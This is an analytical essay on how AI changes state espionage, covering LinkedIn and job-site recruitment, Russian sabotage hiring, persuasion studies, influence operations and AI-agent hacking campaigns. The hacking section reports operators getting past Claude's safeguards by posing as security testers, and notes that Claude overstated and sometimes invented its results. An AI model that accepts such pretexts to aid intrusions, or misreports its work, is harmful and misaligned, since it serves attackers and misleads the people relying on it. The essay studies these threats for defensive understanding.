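Job adverts save recruiters more labour than AI does. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports a shift from messaging targets directly to letting them answer adverts, of which there are now thousands. Applicants identify themselves, so the service doesn't have to find them. Their résumés show where they have worked, and applying suggests that they want money. The mass layoffs that the Trump administration began in early 2025 gave recruiters a new supply of worried former officials, which helped them more than better prose did. After the layoffs began, an advert for "Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees" appeared on Craigslist's Washington jobs board on 6 February. It led to a firm in the network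 that FDD was investigating.

### The headhunters MI5 named

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament on 18 November 2025 about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. It said they were being used to contact people "at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The Five Eyes bulletin blamed Chinese military intelligence, so at least two services appear to use this method. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* says officials believed the pair were genuine headhunters working for Chinese intelligence.

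According to the newspaper report *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, headhunters living in China make the first contact. They refer anyone who responds to an intelligence officer, who poses as a manager or client of the company and commissions a first report. SCSP's hypothetical system MARA follows the same steps but replaces the headhunter with software. A service that adopted it would therefore save the contractors' wages, which may be low, but would still need its officers.

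The headhunters used AI badly. Qiu left the words "suggested hashtags" in her posts, presumably after pasting them from a chatbot, and one picture showed a book with its cover printed across its inside pages. But Qiu and Shen both wrote to targets in broken English, which a chatbot would have corrected. James Price, a former Conservative adviser, ignored a long message from Qiu about a battery company, thinking it was spam or something worse. An aide to a Conservative MP did not answer Shen.

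Better English would have removed one reason for suspicion, but Price might still have ignored a battery company's offer of part-time work. Luke de Pulford, who runs an alliance of legislators critical of China, said that the Chinese send tens of thousands of messages and need only one or two replies. His figures are a campaigner's estimate, but they would explain why the senders did not correct the grammar.

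China denies all of this. After the MI5 alert, its embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander" (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). Its embassy in Washington used nearly the same words after the seizures (Magnier, 2026, *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials*).

Some approaches may not have been attempts at recruitment. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* is a first-hand account by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which had published an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. A "William Harrison" offered its reporters $300 an article, but when he moved to WhatsApp, his account showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" asked for comments on a document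 and sent a link that resembled ones Chinese hackers had used to steal files. Even a target who would never agree to write a report might click on such a link.

### Stage by stage

The table sets these consulting schemes against the stages of the recruitment cycle.

| Stage | How the operators did it | AI use shown | Could software do it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Adverts on job sites, so that candidates came forward | AI-generated portraits and, very probably, web pages | Yes |
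| Assessment | Ranked résumés and asked about contacts and postings | None | Yes for résumés; an interview by an invented face is possible but could go wrong |
| Development | Paid for a trial report, then asked for less public material | None | Largely, because the requests follow a script |
| Recruitment | Pressed for "insider" information, sometimes for secrets | None | Unproven for anyone who knows they are committing a crime |
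| Handling | Encrypted apps and payments under false names | None | Messages and payments, yes; judging whether a report is true, or a source is safe, no |

A few cases illustrate the lower rows of the table. On 11 April 2022, someone claiming to work for an international consulting company messaged Michael Schena, a US State Department employee, on social media. The FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department describes a clumsy recruitment. On 18 May the contact tried five times to pay him $100, and every payment failed. A $500 payment then went through, and about six hours later the contact asked him to send the "pictures" again in higher resolution. Schena held a top-secret clearance and worked on Caribbean affairs, according to The Washington Times (2025), and received thousands of dollars over the following ten months.

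Only five weeks passed between the first message and the request for clearer pictures, and a model could have written every message in that account without the skill of a gifted case officer. Schena's case is therefore the best evidence that a machine might take an official with real access through the early stages of recruitment. It does not show that a service would rely on a machine alone, since prosecutors said that he later travelled to Peru, where a contact gave him $10,000 in cash and a phone.

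Other American cases also involve people on the ground. The FBI accuses Thomas Pauken, an American who worked for Chinese state media, of helping a Ministry of State Security officer to recruit a Trump administration employee. The Daily Wire reports that Pauken met the employee at a Washington hotel in February 2026, handed over a SIM card and offered a $10,000 bonus for working for an officer called "Cathy". The meeting was apparently an FBI sting. According to the affidavit quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Chinese officers had been giving Pauken tasks and communication devices since at least 2019. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over attempts to recruit American service members, and the FBI's director said they had used dead drops in the United States.

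Cases that involve physical activity may be easier to bring to court, because investigators can photograph a hotel meeting or watch a dead drop. A source who never met anyone might still be at work undetected. Even so, Chinese services appear to send a person when the target has something worth the risk, and they also use adverts and trial reports to seek sources in large numbers.

### Strangers hired to light fires

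Russian intelligence services have recruited helpers for sabotage through Telegram since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, partly because European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old from Leicestershire, contacted accounts linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and in March 2024 arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Jake Reeves, who helped him recruit the arsonists, to 12.

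Earl's contact used the name Privet Bot (*privet* is Russian for "hi"), but prosecutors presented the account as a person's and did not suggest that AI wrote the messages. Software might have written them without much trouble. The contact suggested targets, discussed money, and recommended *The Americans*, a television series about Soviet spies, as a manual. Earl himself did the hardest part, finding others to set the fire.

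Recruiters pay little for such work. A Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024, and Lithuanian prosecutors, who blamed Russian military intelligence, said his recruiters had promised him €10,000 and a BMW. A court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison. Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, describes similar recruitment by Iran. In October 2024 Israeli prosecutors charged Vladislav Victorson, a 30-year-old from near Tel Aviv, who allegedly began by spraying graffiti for a contact on social media, then burned cars and agreed to carry out a killing. He had received about $5,000. The escalation resembles that in the consulting schemes, although this work was plainly criminal from early on. Public accounts of these cases do not mention any use of generative AI.

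Relationships with helpers hired for sabotage such as arson are the easiest to automate because the service loses little if they fail. The helper needs no access to secrets, only the ability to reach the target and start a fire, and the service can check the result by asking for a video or reading the local news. It also matters little whether the helper is genuine or a trap. In an invented example, a service that would lose $500 on a failed hire and gain $50,000 from a fire needs only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of success to break even. With an important source, a trap may lead to a death or the loss of a whole network.

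For more serious jobs, recruiters again risk being reported to the police. In 2021 Shahram Poursafi, an Iranian whom American prosecutors linked to the Revolutionary Guards, met someone on social media and then tried to arrange the murder of John Bolton, a former US national security adviser. An affidavit published by the Justice Department says that he gave his real name, told the person he was in Iran and offered more than $250,000. The man he thought he was hiring was an FBI informant. Automation would have let Poursafi approach more strangers, any of whom could have reported him.

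### What experiments have found

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can persuade an official to commit treason. They have tested less serious tasks, and in most of those tests the models did at least as well as people.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans briefly debate a topic online with either a person or GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than a person 64 percent of the time. Without them, it did about as well as a person. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had more than 1,200 people take a quiz while a chat partner steered them toward a right or wrong answer. The human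 partners could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the model's steering about 68 percent of the time and the humans' about 60 percent.

A much larger study gives less support to tailoring messages to individuals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on more than 700 political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to half, while giving it personal details about the listener added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models also made more false statements. A spy may be willing to deceive, but more false statements increase the chance that an expert will notice a mistake.

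The two findings on personal details may be compatible, since GPT-4's short debates and the British conversations differed in topic and method. SCSP expects a system that learns which approach works on which personality, but the British study, the larger of the two, suggests that most of the gain comes from being generally convincing. If so, a service would need the profile less, except to decide whom to approach.

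Espionage depends more on attachment than on argument. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) had nearly 500 people exchange personal questions and answers by text in a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close. After the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one if the researchers had told them the AI was human. They felt less close when they knew it was an AI, which supports SCSP's worry about sources who discover that a friend is a machine.

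The closest test of a recruiter's work is a study of romance baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then push them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and five victims. They concluded that software could take over 87 percent of the labour, which was routine conversation, and that the gangs already used language models widely. In a blinded experiment, about two dozen volunteers chatted for a week with human operators and an AI agent. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and 46 percent complied with a harmless request from it, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations.

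The experiment had too few volunteers for the exact gap between 46 and 18 percent to mean much, but the direction is striking because the human had the same week to build trust. A harmless request from a friend of one week is also very similar to an officer's first small request, so the experiment is good evidence about the development stage. The models in all these experiments are at least a year old, and newer ones are likely to do better.

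None of the experiments measured whether a person would commit a crime that could put them in prison for life. The volunteers had agreed to take part, knew that researchers were behind it, and lost nothing by saying yes. An official who has had security briefings has reasons to ignore a stranger from the start. Average effects also matter less to an intelligence service than to a political campaign, which gains if a thousand people each move slightly. A service gains nothing from a thousand officials who feel a little warmer toward it. It needs the one who will hand over secrets, and no experiment of this size could find such a person or show what persuaded them.

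Victims of romance baiting lose their savings, which shows that people will take ruinous risks for someone they have met only online. But these victims believe they are investing, and the recruits to the fake consulting firms believed they were consulting. The experiments and the fraud both support the view that software can persuade people to do a great deal when they misunderstand what they are doing, but they are much weaker evidence that it can persuade people who understand what they are being asked to do.

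### Three kinds of recruit

Whether recruitment can be automated therefore depends on whom the service is recruiting.

| | One-off helper | Unwitting consultant | Long-term source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person thinks the work is | A paid job, often openly criminal | Research for a private client | Spying, though perhaps for the wrong country |
| What the service needs from them | To be near the target | Knowledge and contacts, mostly unclassified | Continuing access to secrets |
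| How long it lasts | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Years |
| How the service checks the result | A video or a news report | Comparison with other reports | Slow vetting that can fail |
| What the service loses if it ends badly | The fee | A website and a false name | Years of work, and perhaps a life |
| AI use shown in public cases | None in those above | Portraits and probably web pages | None |
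| What software could do | Nearly everything except the deed | The advert, the vetting of résumés and most of the conversation | Search, first messages and drafts for an officer |

The consultant is the most important of the three for the forecasts, because a service can find sources among its consultants. Schena began as one, and so, in effect, did Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt. A supposed headhunter approached Mallory on LinkedIn in 2017, and he later met Chinese officers in Shanghai and sold them secrets. Yeo's 400 résumés were a list of candidates that any service would want. If software can run hundreds of consultants at once, officers can pick out the few with real access and meet those themselves. SCSP's forecast would then be right about the early stage, when a service handles many candidates, even if the sceptics were right about the final stage, when it recruits a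 few.

The method is also most likely to fail when the service tries to turn a consultant into a source. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) quotes an FBI official who said that much of the information behind the seizures came from people who had noticed something odd, such as payment in cryptocurrency, and reported it. As a service asks for more sensitive material, the consultant has more reason to wonder who the client is. A human officer may sense this doubt and slow down. Software could be trained to do the same, but nobody has published evidence that it can distinguish a nervous consultant from one who has already contacted the FBI.

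Another weakness of hiring cheap consultants is that they can ask a chatbot to do the work. A $300 article about China's policy in the Pacific written this way may look as good as an honest report by a former analyst. Mulligan's warning about fabricators applies with more force here, because the recruiter has usually never met the writer and is paying for material that needs no special access. A service that used software to commission reports from a thousand consultants could find that software had also written them. Its officers would then have to spend the time they had saved on working out which reports contained anything the consultants themselves knew.

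## What influence operations show about output and effect

Recruitment stays secret for so long that nobody can yet count the sources AI has helped recruit. Influence operations leave much more evidence because operators have to show people their material. Platforms can count the views, and AI companies can sometimes see how the operators made the material. If a state that produces ten times as much with AI also achieves ten times as much, the evidence should appear first in influence operations.

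### How an operation runs

The operators of an influence campaign have to make something, place it where people might see it, get others to spread it and find out whether it worked. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University have followed a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 through these steps, and described it in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The operators first invent a story, such as a claim that the wife of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery in New York. They put it online, then use social media influencers, much as a marketing company would, to spread it to communities that want it to be true. If it catches on, ordinary people repeat it without knowing it came from Russia. Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering.

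Generative AI has made material for influence operations almost free to produce. It can generate an article, a portrait of the supposed author or a Spanish translation in seconds. Publishing the material has become cheaper too, because software can build a plausible news site and, more recently, open the accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that AI agents had set up networks of fake accounts for Iran, China and groups in Israel and filled them with false posts with little human help, though the campaigns were crude.

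Getting people to spread a story is harder to automate than producing one. Thousands of fake accounts can repost one another's messages without any real person noticing, whereas an influencer's followers chose to listen. Influence operations may get round this if chatbots repeat their claims. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and AI assistants made by Google and Microsoft repeated some of its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would ignore an anonymous clip might believe the same claim from an assistant. The damage depends on how many voters asked the assistants about the claims, which outsiders cannot see.

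Operators still struggle to find out whether a story worked. They can count views and reposts and use a language model to sort thousands of replies by mood, but neither method shows what readers who don't respond believe afterward.

### Who sees the material

Rybar is the best example of an operation with a large audience. It calls itself a military analysis centre, and its founder, Mikhail Zvinchuk, used to work in the Russian defence ministry's press service. Its main Telegram channel has more than a million subscribers, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. In 2024 the US State Department accused Rybar of interfering in American elections and offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind it. Britain sanctioned the company and Zvinchuk in December 2025. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, said its affiliates in 28 languages reached millions of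 people and it used "AI driven content", Firstpost reported.

On 13 July 2026 Britain sanctioned ten Rybar affiliates, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026). It also sanctioned leaders of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that day, according to The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). By then Britain had sanctioned 106 people and organisations for Russian information warfare since October 2024.

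In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, blocked accounts linked to Rybar. The Insider reports that Rybar's team had used ChatGPT as a "content farm" for texts in Russian, English and Spanish. But Rybar probably owes its million subscribers more to the detailed reports on the war in Ukraine that made its name than to ChatGPT. Translation is a more plausible benefit of AI, because it can reach readers whom the Russian channel could not.

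On 25 August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted another operation that used its software, a Russia-linked campaign of AI-generated social media posts and a website full of copied or misattributed academic work. The company judged that the campaign had attracted relatively small audiences, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia's Information War Against the West* (2026). OpenAI has some reason to play down what people achieve with its products. Still, the contrast with Rybar suggests that an operation's following matters more than the software it uses.

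Deepfakes attract attention more easily, but their view counts can be misleading. In August 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, examined AI-generated videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips circulated on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even if every view had come from a different Ukrainian, the clips would have reached less than half a percent of a population of around 30 million. Many viewers were presumably Russians or people who already agreed with the channels. The article suggests that such clips can also make people doubt what the lawmakers really say later, which is close to Mulligan's forecast of general distrust. View counts do not measure that effect.

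China's plans look more ambitious. *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports on an August 2025 essay by two Vanderbilt University professors about leaked documents linked to GoLaxy, a private Chinese company. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false identities designed to last. A podcast by Lawfare, a website on national security law, discussed GoLaxy's operations against the Hong Kong protests of 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

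GoLaxy's public platform works with DeepSeek-R1, one of China's leading models, according to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). But DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, after both operations, so neither operation can show what the model adds. Taiwan's voters chose the presidential candidate whom Beijing opposed, although the system may have lost him some votes. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says only that the company "seems to be" using generative AI in this way. Internal documents are better evidence than an outsider's guess, but a contractor's documents may also describe what it hopes to sell.

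### Production, persuasion and power

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) separates three things that reports on influence operations often conflate. Production is what the operators make, persuasion is a change in what someone thinks, and power is a change in what a government or a society does. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. States want power in this sense, but most of the available numbers measure production.

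DiResta's first examples show how varied production has become. Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help write the guiding principles of their influence work and plan the funeral of the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to write articles. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) asked whether propagandists would build specialized models or use general ones. Most cases known so far involve general ones.

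The best before-and-after comparison is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site began using generative AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment cannot show how many people would have come across the articles on their own, because the researchers gave participants the articles to read.

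Readers' attention probably limits what an influence operation gains from publishing more. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a week and each gets 200 readers, for a total of 20,000 readings. If AI lets the site publish 1,000 articles a week but its readers have no more time, each article gets 20 readers and the total stays the same. The site gains only if the extra articles reach new people, for example in another language, or if one of them happens to spread widely. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the analysis company Graphika, found that AI had mainly made real influence operations faster and larger, although researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated.

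Linvill and Warren use a better measure of effect than views. They chose 11 Storm-1516 stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, spread over about a year and a half, that contained words nobody had previously connected with him. For example, almost nobody on the social network X had mentioned Zelenskyy and a yacht together, so any sudden rise in posts containing both must have come from the story. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8 percent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X.

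That is a large share for a lie, but it includes people who mocked or corrected the story as well as those who believed it. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, so the campaign's failures may be missing. The figure also doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Storm-1516 needed a new lie and influencers willing to spread it, and people could write 11 stories without AI.

Linvill thinks the campaign was trying to change what people talked about rather than what they believed. Politicians often read social media as a sign of what voters think, so a story may affect a decision even if few readers believe it. In DiResta's terms, production can sometimes lead to power without much persuasion. The number of people persuaded is therefore a poor test on its own, but an effect on decisions is harder to check because politicians rarely say which posts influenced them.

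| Operation | AI's known part | Known reach | Change in beliefs or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar | Texts in three languages | More than 1 million subscribers to the main channel | None shown |
| Campaign OpenAI disrupted in August 2026 | Social media posts | Relatively small | None shown |
| False Ukrainian lawmakers | The videos | About 130,000 views in two weeks | None shown |
| GoLaxy | Profiles and false identities, according to leaked papers | Unknown | None shown |
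| Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy | Not separated from human work | About 8 percent of talk about him on X for a week | A change in the subject of conversation |

The cases support SCSP's forecast about output and the sceptics' forecast about results. The campaign with the best-measured effect depended on influencers, which supports the sceptics' view that writing the message was never the hard part.

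### When a small audience is enough

A defender of the expansion view could reply that audience size is the wrong test. Posts that reach only 5,000 people may have succeeded if the target was one town rather than a whole country. Jennion, in *Disinformation Goes Local*, an article for the British Foreign Policy Group, argues that Russian interference in British politics is becoming more local and more dependent on AI.

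An influence campaign can have a better chance of changing an election result if it concentrates on one district. Suppose a candidate leads by 400 votes. Each voter who switches to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so 201 switches change the result. A campaign that reached 10,000 voters in that district would need to persuade only about one in fifty. Reaching 10,000 people scattered across the country would almost certainly change nothing. AI helps with local campaigns because a model can learn a good deal about a small town's quarrels from the local press, whereas the town used to be too minor to justify a writer who knew them.

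The audience can be even smaller. The fake Umerov needed to fool only a few presidential advisers to get a recording that Russian state media could use. In December 2026, an anonymously posted forgery of a call transcript between the British and French leaders caused a diplomatic row within days, though nobody has shown that AI produced it.

This reply supports mass production less than it appears to. If a few officials are the real target, one good forgery and someone who knows what those officials fear are more useful than a thousand more articles. The reply can also excuse any failure, because anyone can claim that an operation that reached almost nobody was meant for a small audience. Evidence of the intended target has to come from elsewhere, such as the operators' own plans, so leaked documents like GoLaxy's are more useful than another count of posts.

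### What would bear out Metreweli's forecast

In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, given at the Doha Forum, the head of MI6 said that "technology makes deception cheap" and listed the loss of trust among the main dangers of the time. According to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), she expects more "cognitive warfare" as Russia sharply increases its misinformation budget and AI allows "personalised manipulation" on a larger scale. Her example, the forged transcript, was the same for everyone who read it, so it illustrates how a falsehood spreads but not personalised manipulation.

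Some evidence supports the forecast. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand discusses experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates, and others in which they durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the large British study of political persuasion found that using personal details about the listener made conversations very little more persuasive. Metreweli may therefore be right that software will manipulate people one at a time but wrong to expect personalisation to matter most.

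A bigger Russian budget or a higher count of fake accounts would not settle the matter. Jackson and Hendrix report that X removed one network of 200,000 accounts, but a network of that size can still have almost no real readers. Logs would be better evidence if they showed that an operator's software tailored its messages to what it knew about each recipient and held real conversations with those who answered. A comparison between people who received tailored messages and similar people who received standard ones would be stronger still. Operators might run such tests themselves, as advertisers do, and their results could leak.

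Even a real effect would be hard to detect from outside. Suppose a campaign moves support for arming Ukraine from 50 to 49 percent. A survey would need about 40,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, while an ordinary opinion poll questions about a thousand. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb, n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where n is the number of people in each group, p is the starting share and d is the change (here, 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01²). The lack of a measured effect is therefore only weak evidence that there was none, even though a one-point change can decide a close referendum.

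Fewer people now study influence operations, at least in the United States. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) uses X's removal of a Chinese bot network to criticise the dismantling of the American organisations that studied such campaigns, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. If governments stop measuring these campaigns, Metreweli's forecast could come true without anyone being able to prove it.

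### What carries over to recruiting sources

Some of this applies directly to espionage. Recruiters can use the same software as propagandists to invent an expert with a face and a publication history, in any language. The studies also suggest that machine-written text can be as good as what officers or their contractors write. Limited attention hampers both propaganda and recruitment, because an official who receives fifty flattering messages a week is less likely to answer any one of them.

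A failed attempt can do more harm when recruiting sources than in an influence operation. An ignored post does no damage, and its author can try another an hour later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 5,000 succeeds in either case. Ten thousand posts produce two stories that catch on, and the rest are ignored. Ten thousand approaches to officials produce two sources, but if one official in a hundred reports the approach, investigators also get a hundred reports to compare. The false names, wording and accounts in those reports may lead them to the two sources.

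Once a story catches on, strangers pass it along without further help from its authors. A recruited source, by contrast, has to act alone and keep quiet, perhaps for years, and needs an officer who can keep them safe. Storm-1516 could also accept that most people who saw its stories disbelieved them, as long as they talked about them, but a potential source who only half believes a recruiter may go to the police.

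Profiles are the most likely link between influence operations and the recruitment of agents. A system like GoLaxy's, which collects what people write and infers what motivates them, would interest a recruiter as much as a propagandist. It could search for officials who complain about their employers or their debts as easily as for voters who might respond to a slogan. A service that had already paid for such a system to spread propaganda could use it to spot potential recruits at little extra cost, and leave an officer to decide which were worth the risk of an approach.

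## What AI agents do to the cost and scale of operations

Hacking is the easiest kind of state operation to hand over to AI agents because it can often succeed without anyone's cooperation, and the hacker knows at once whether an attempt worked. Propaganda, by contrast, depends on readers, and recruitment depends on an official willing to take a risk. Hacking is also where the public record shows most clearly how much of the work AI agents do.

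### A campaign that agents mostly ran

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic spent ten days closing accounts, warning victims and passing what it learned to the authorities.

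The operators chose the targets. The agents then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value and kept records of everything. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, to allow the use of stolen passwords, and to decide what data to take. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. Once the group had what it wanted, it seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

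SCSP wanted American officers to keep control at similar points in a recruitment, on ethical and legal grounds. The Chinese group's reason was presumably practical, since a mistake at any of these points could expose the whole operation. SCSP warned that rivals have no constraints, which may be true of their laws, but this group still kept people in charge of the riskiest decisions.

Human approval limits growth here as it would in recruitment. If people do 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run at most five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. If agents did 85 of the 100 hours of skilled work that a campaign used to take, the staff could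 run nearly seven campaigns in the time that one used to take. If checking the agents' results added ten hours to each campaign, they could run only four.

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests to its own model and could not see work the group did with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use several companies' models. Agents' share of the whole campaign may therefore have been lower than 80 percent. Anthropic also has the usual commercial interest in publicising such a case, and in 2025 it published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution. Even so, the evidence is much stronger than for any case of AI-assisted recruitment, because Anthropic could see the instructions and the results.

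The operators used what was in effect a false flag to get past Claude's safeguards, claiming to work for security firms and to be testing their clients' defences.

### What the 2026 reports add

A year later, Anthropic published a second large set of cases, this time with technical traces. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that Anthropic closed between December 2025 and August 2026. The most important case for espionage is a Russian group that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers who Western governments say work for Russia's SVR. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

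The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took whole mailboxes and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system from makers of drone parts, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied it. It also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. It targeted WhatsApp accounts too, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

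A person still chose each target. Between those choices, agents prepared and sent the deceptive emails, watched for victims and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious software, and rebuilt it when they had. Detection used to set hackers back by weeks of programming, but it now sets this group back much less.

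The other espionage case involved Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. It also ran 13 agents on a schedule to download public material such as military doctrine and American defence contract notices. Software then turned the results into summaries styled as intelligence reports. The subjects matched a state's interests, but the attacks carried out by hand were all on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence service. The group may have been contractors or students building a portfolio.

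A French-speaking activist working alone did about as well as the Chinese state group. In the spring of 2026 the activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The state group had got inside a handful of its 30 targets in 2025. Those targets were probably better defended, and the activist may have had a better model, but until recently a lone activist's results would not have been comparable to a state group's. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

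Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also reported in May 2026 that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. By September the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it was safe to assume that all such attackers used AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Earlier that year, agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

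The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what Google believes is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. Russian-speaking hackers carried it out, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The victims' data suggests that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google named no group or state, so the case is evidence of what the tools can do, but not that an intelligence service has used them this way. Google also saw a group linked to China building an automated system, probably for espionage.

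A year earlier, Anthropic had thought that results invented by the AI were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They matter less when software can test each result itself, for example by trying a stolen password on the account. A recruiter cannot test a new source's honesty that quickly.

The automated attacks also had weaknesses. The Russian-speaking hackers' system left obvious traces, which are a bigger problem for an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail for years than for thieves who leave quickly. Much of what attackers produce with AI does not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Successful attacks have still increased. Google counted 22 flaws in August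 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, though this does not show that AI found them all.

Other companies report more routine uses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of fake personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States. Its operators used ChatGPT to write code that logged in to accounts and managed replies on several platforms, and to tidy spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) judges that AI is lowering the cost of sophisticated attacks, but still lists deceiving people as one of the main ways attackers get in.

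| Operation | Targets | Known results | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins | Chose targets, approved the riskiest steps, checked results |
| Russian group linked to Midnight Blizzard, 2025–26 | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, identity records | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions |
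| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, 2025–26 | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' records, access to a retailer | Built the tools, read the output, carried out some attacks by hand |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14 | One person directed everything |
| Russian-speaking hackers, 2026 | French websites | Successful break-ins | Built the system, then took no part in the attacks |

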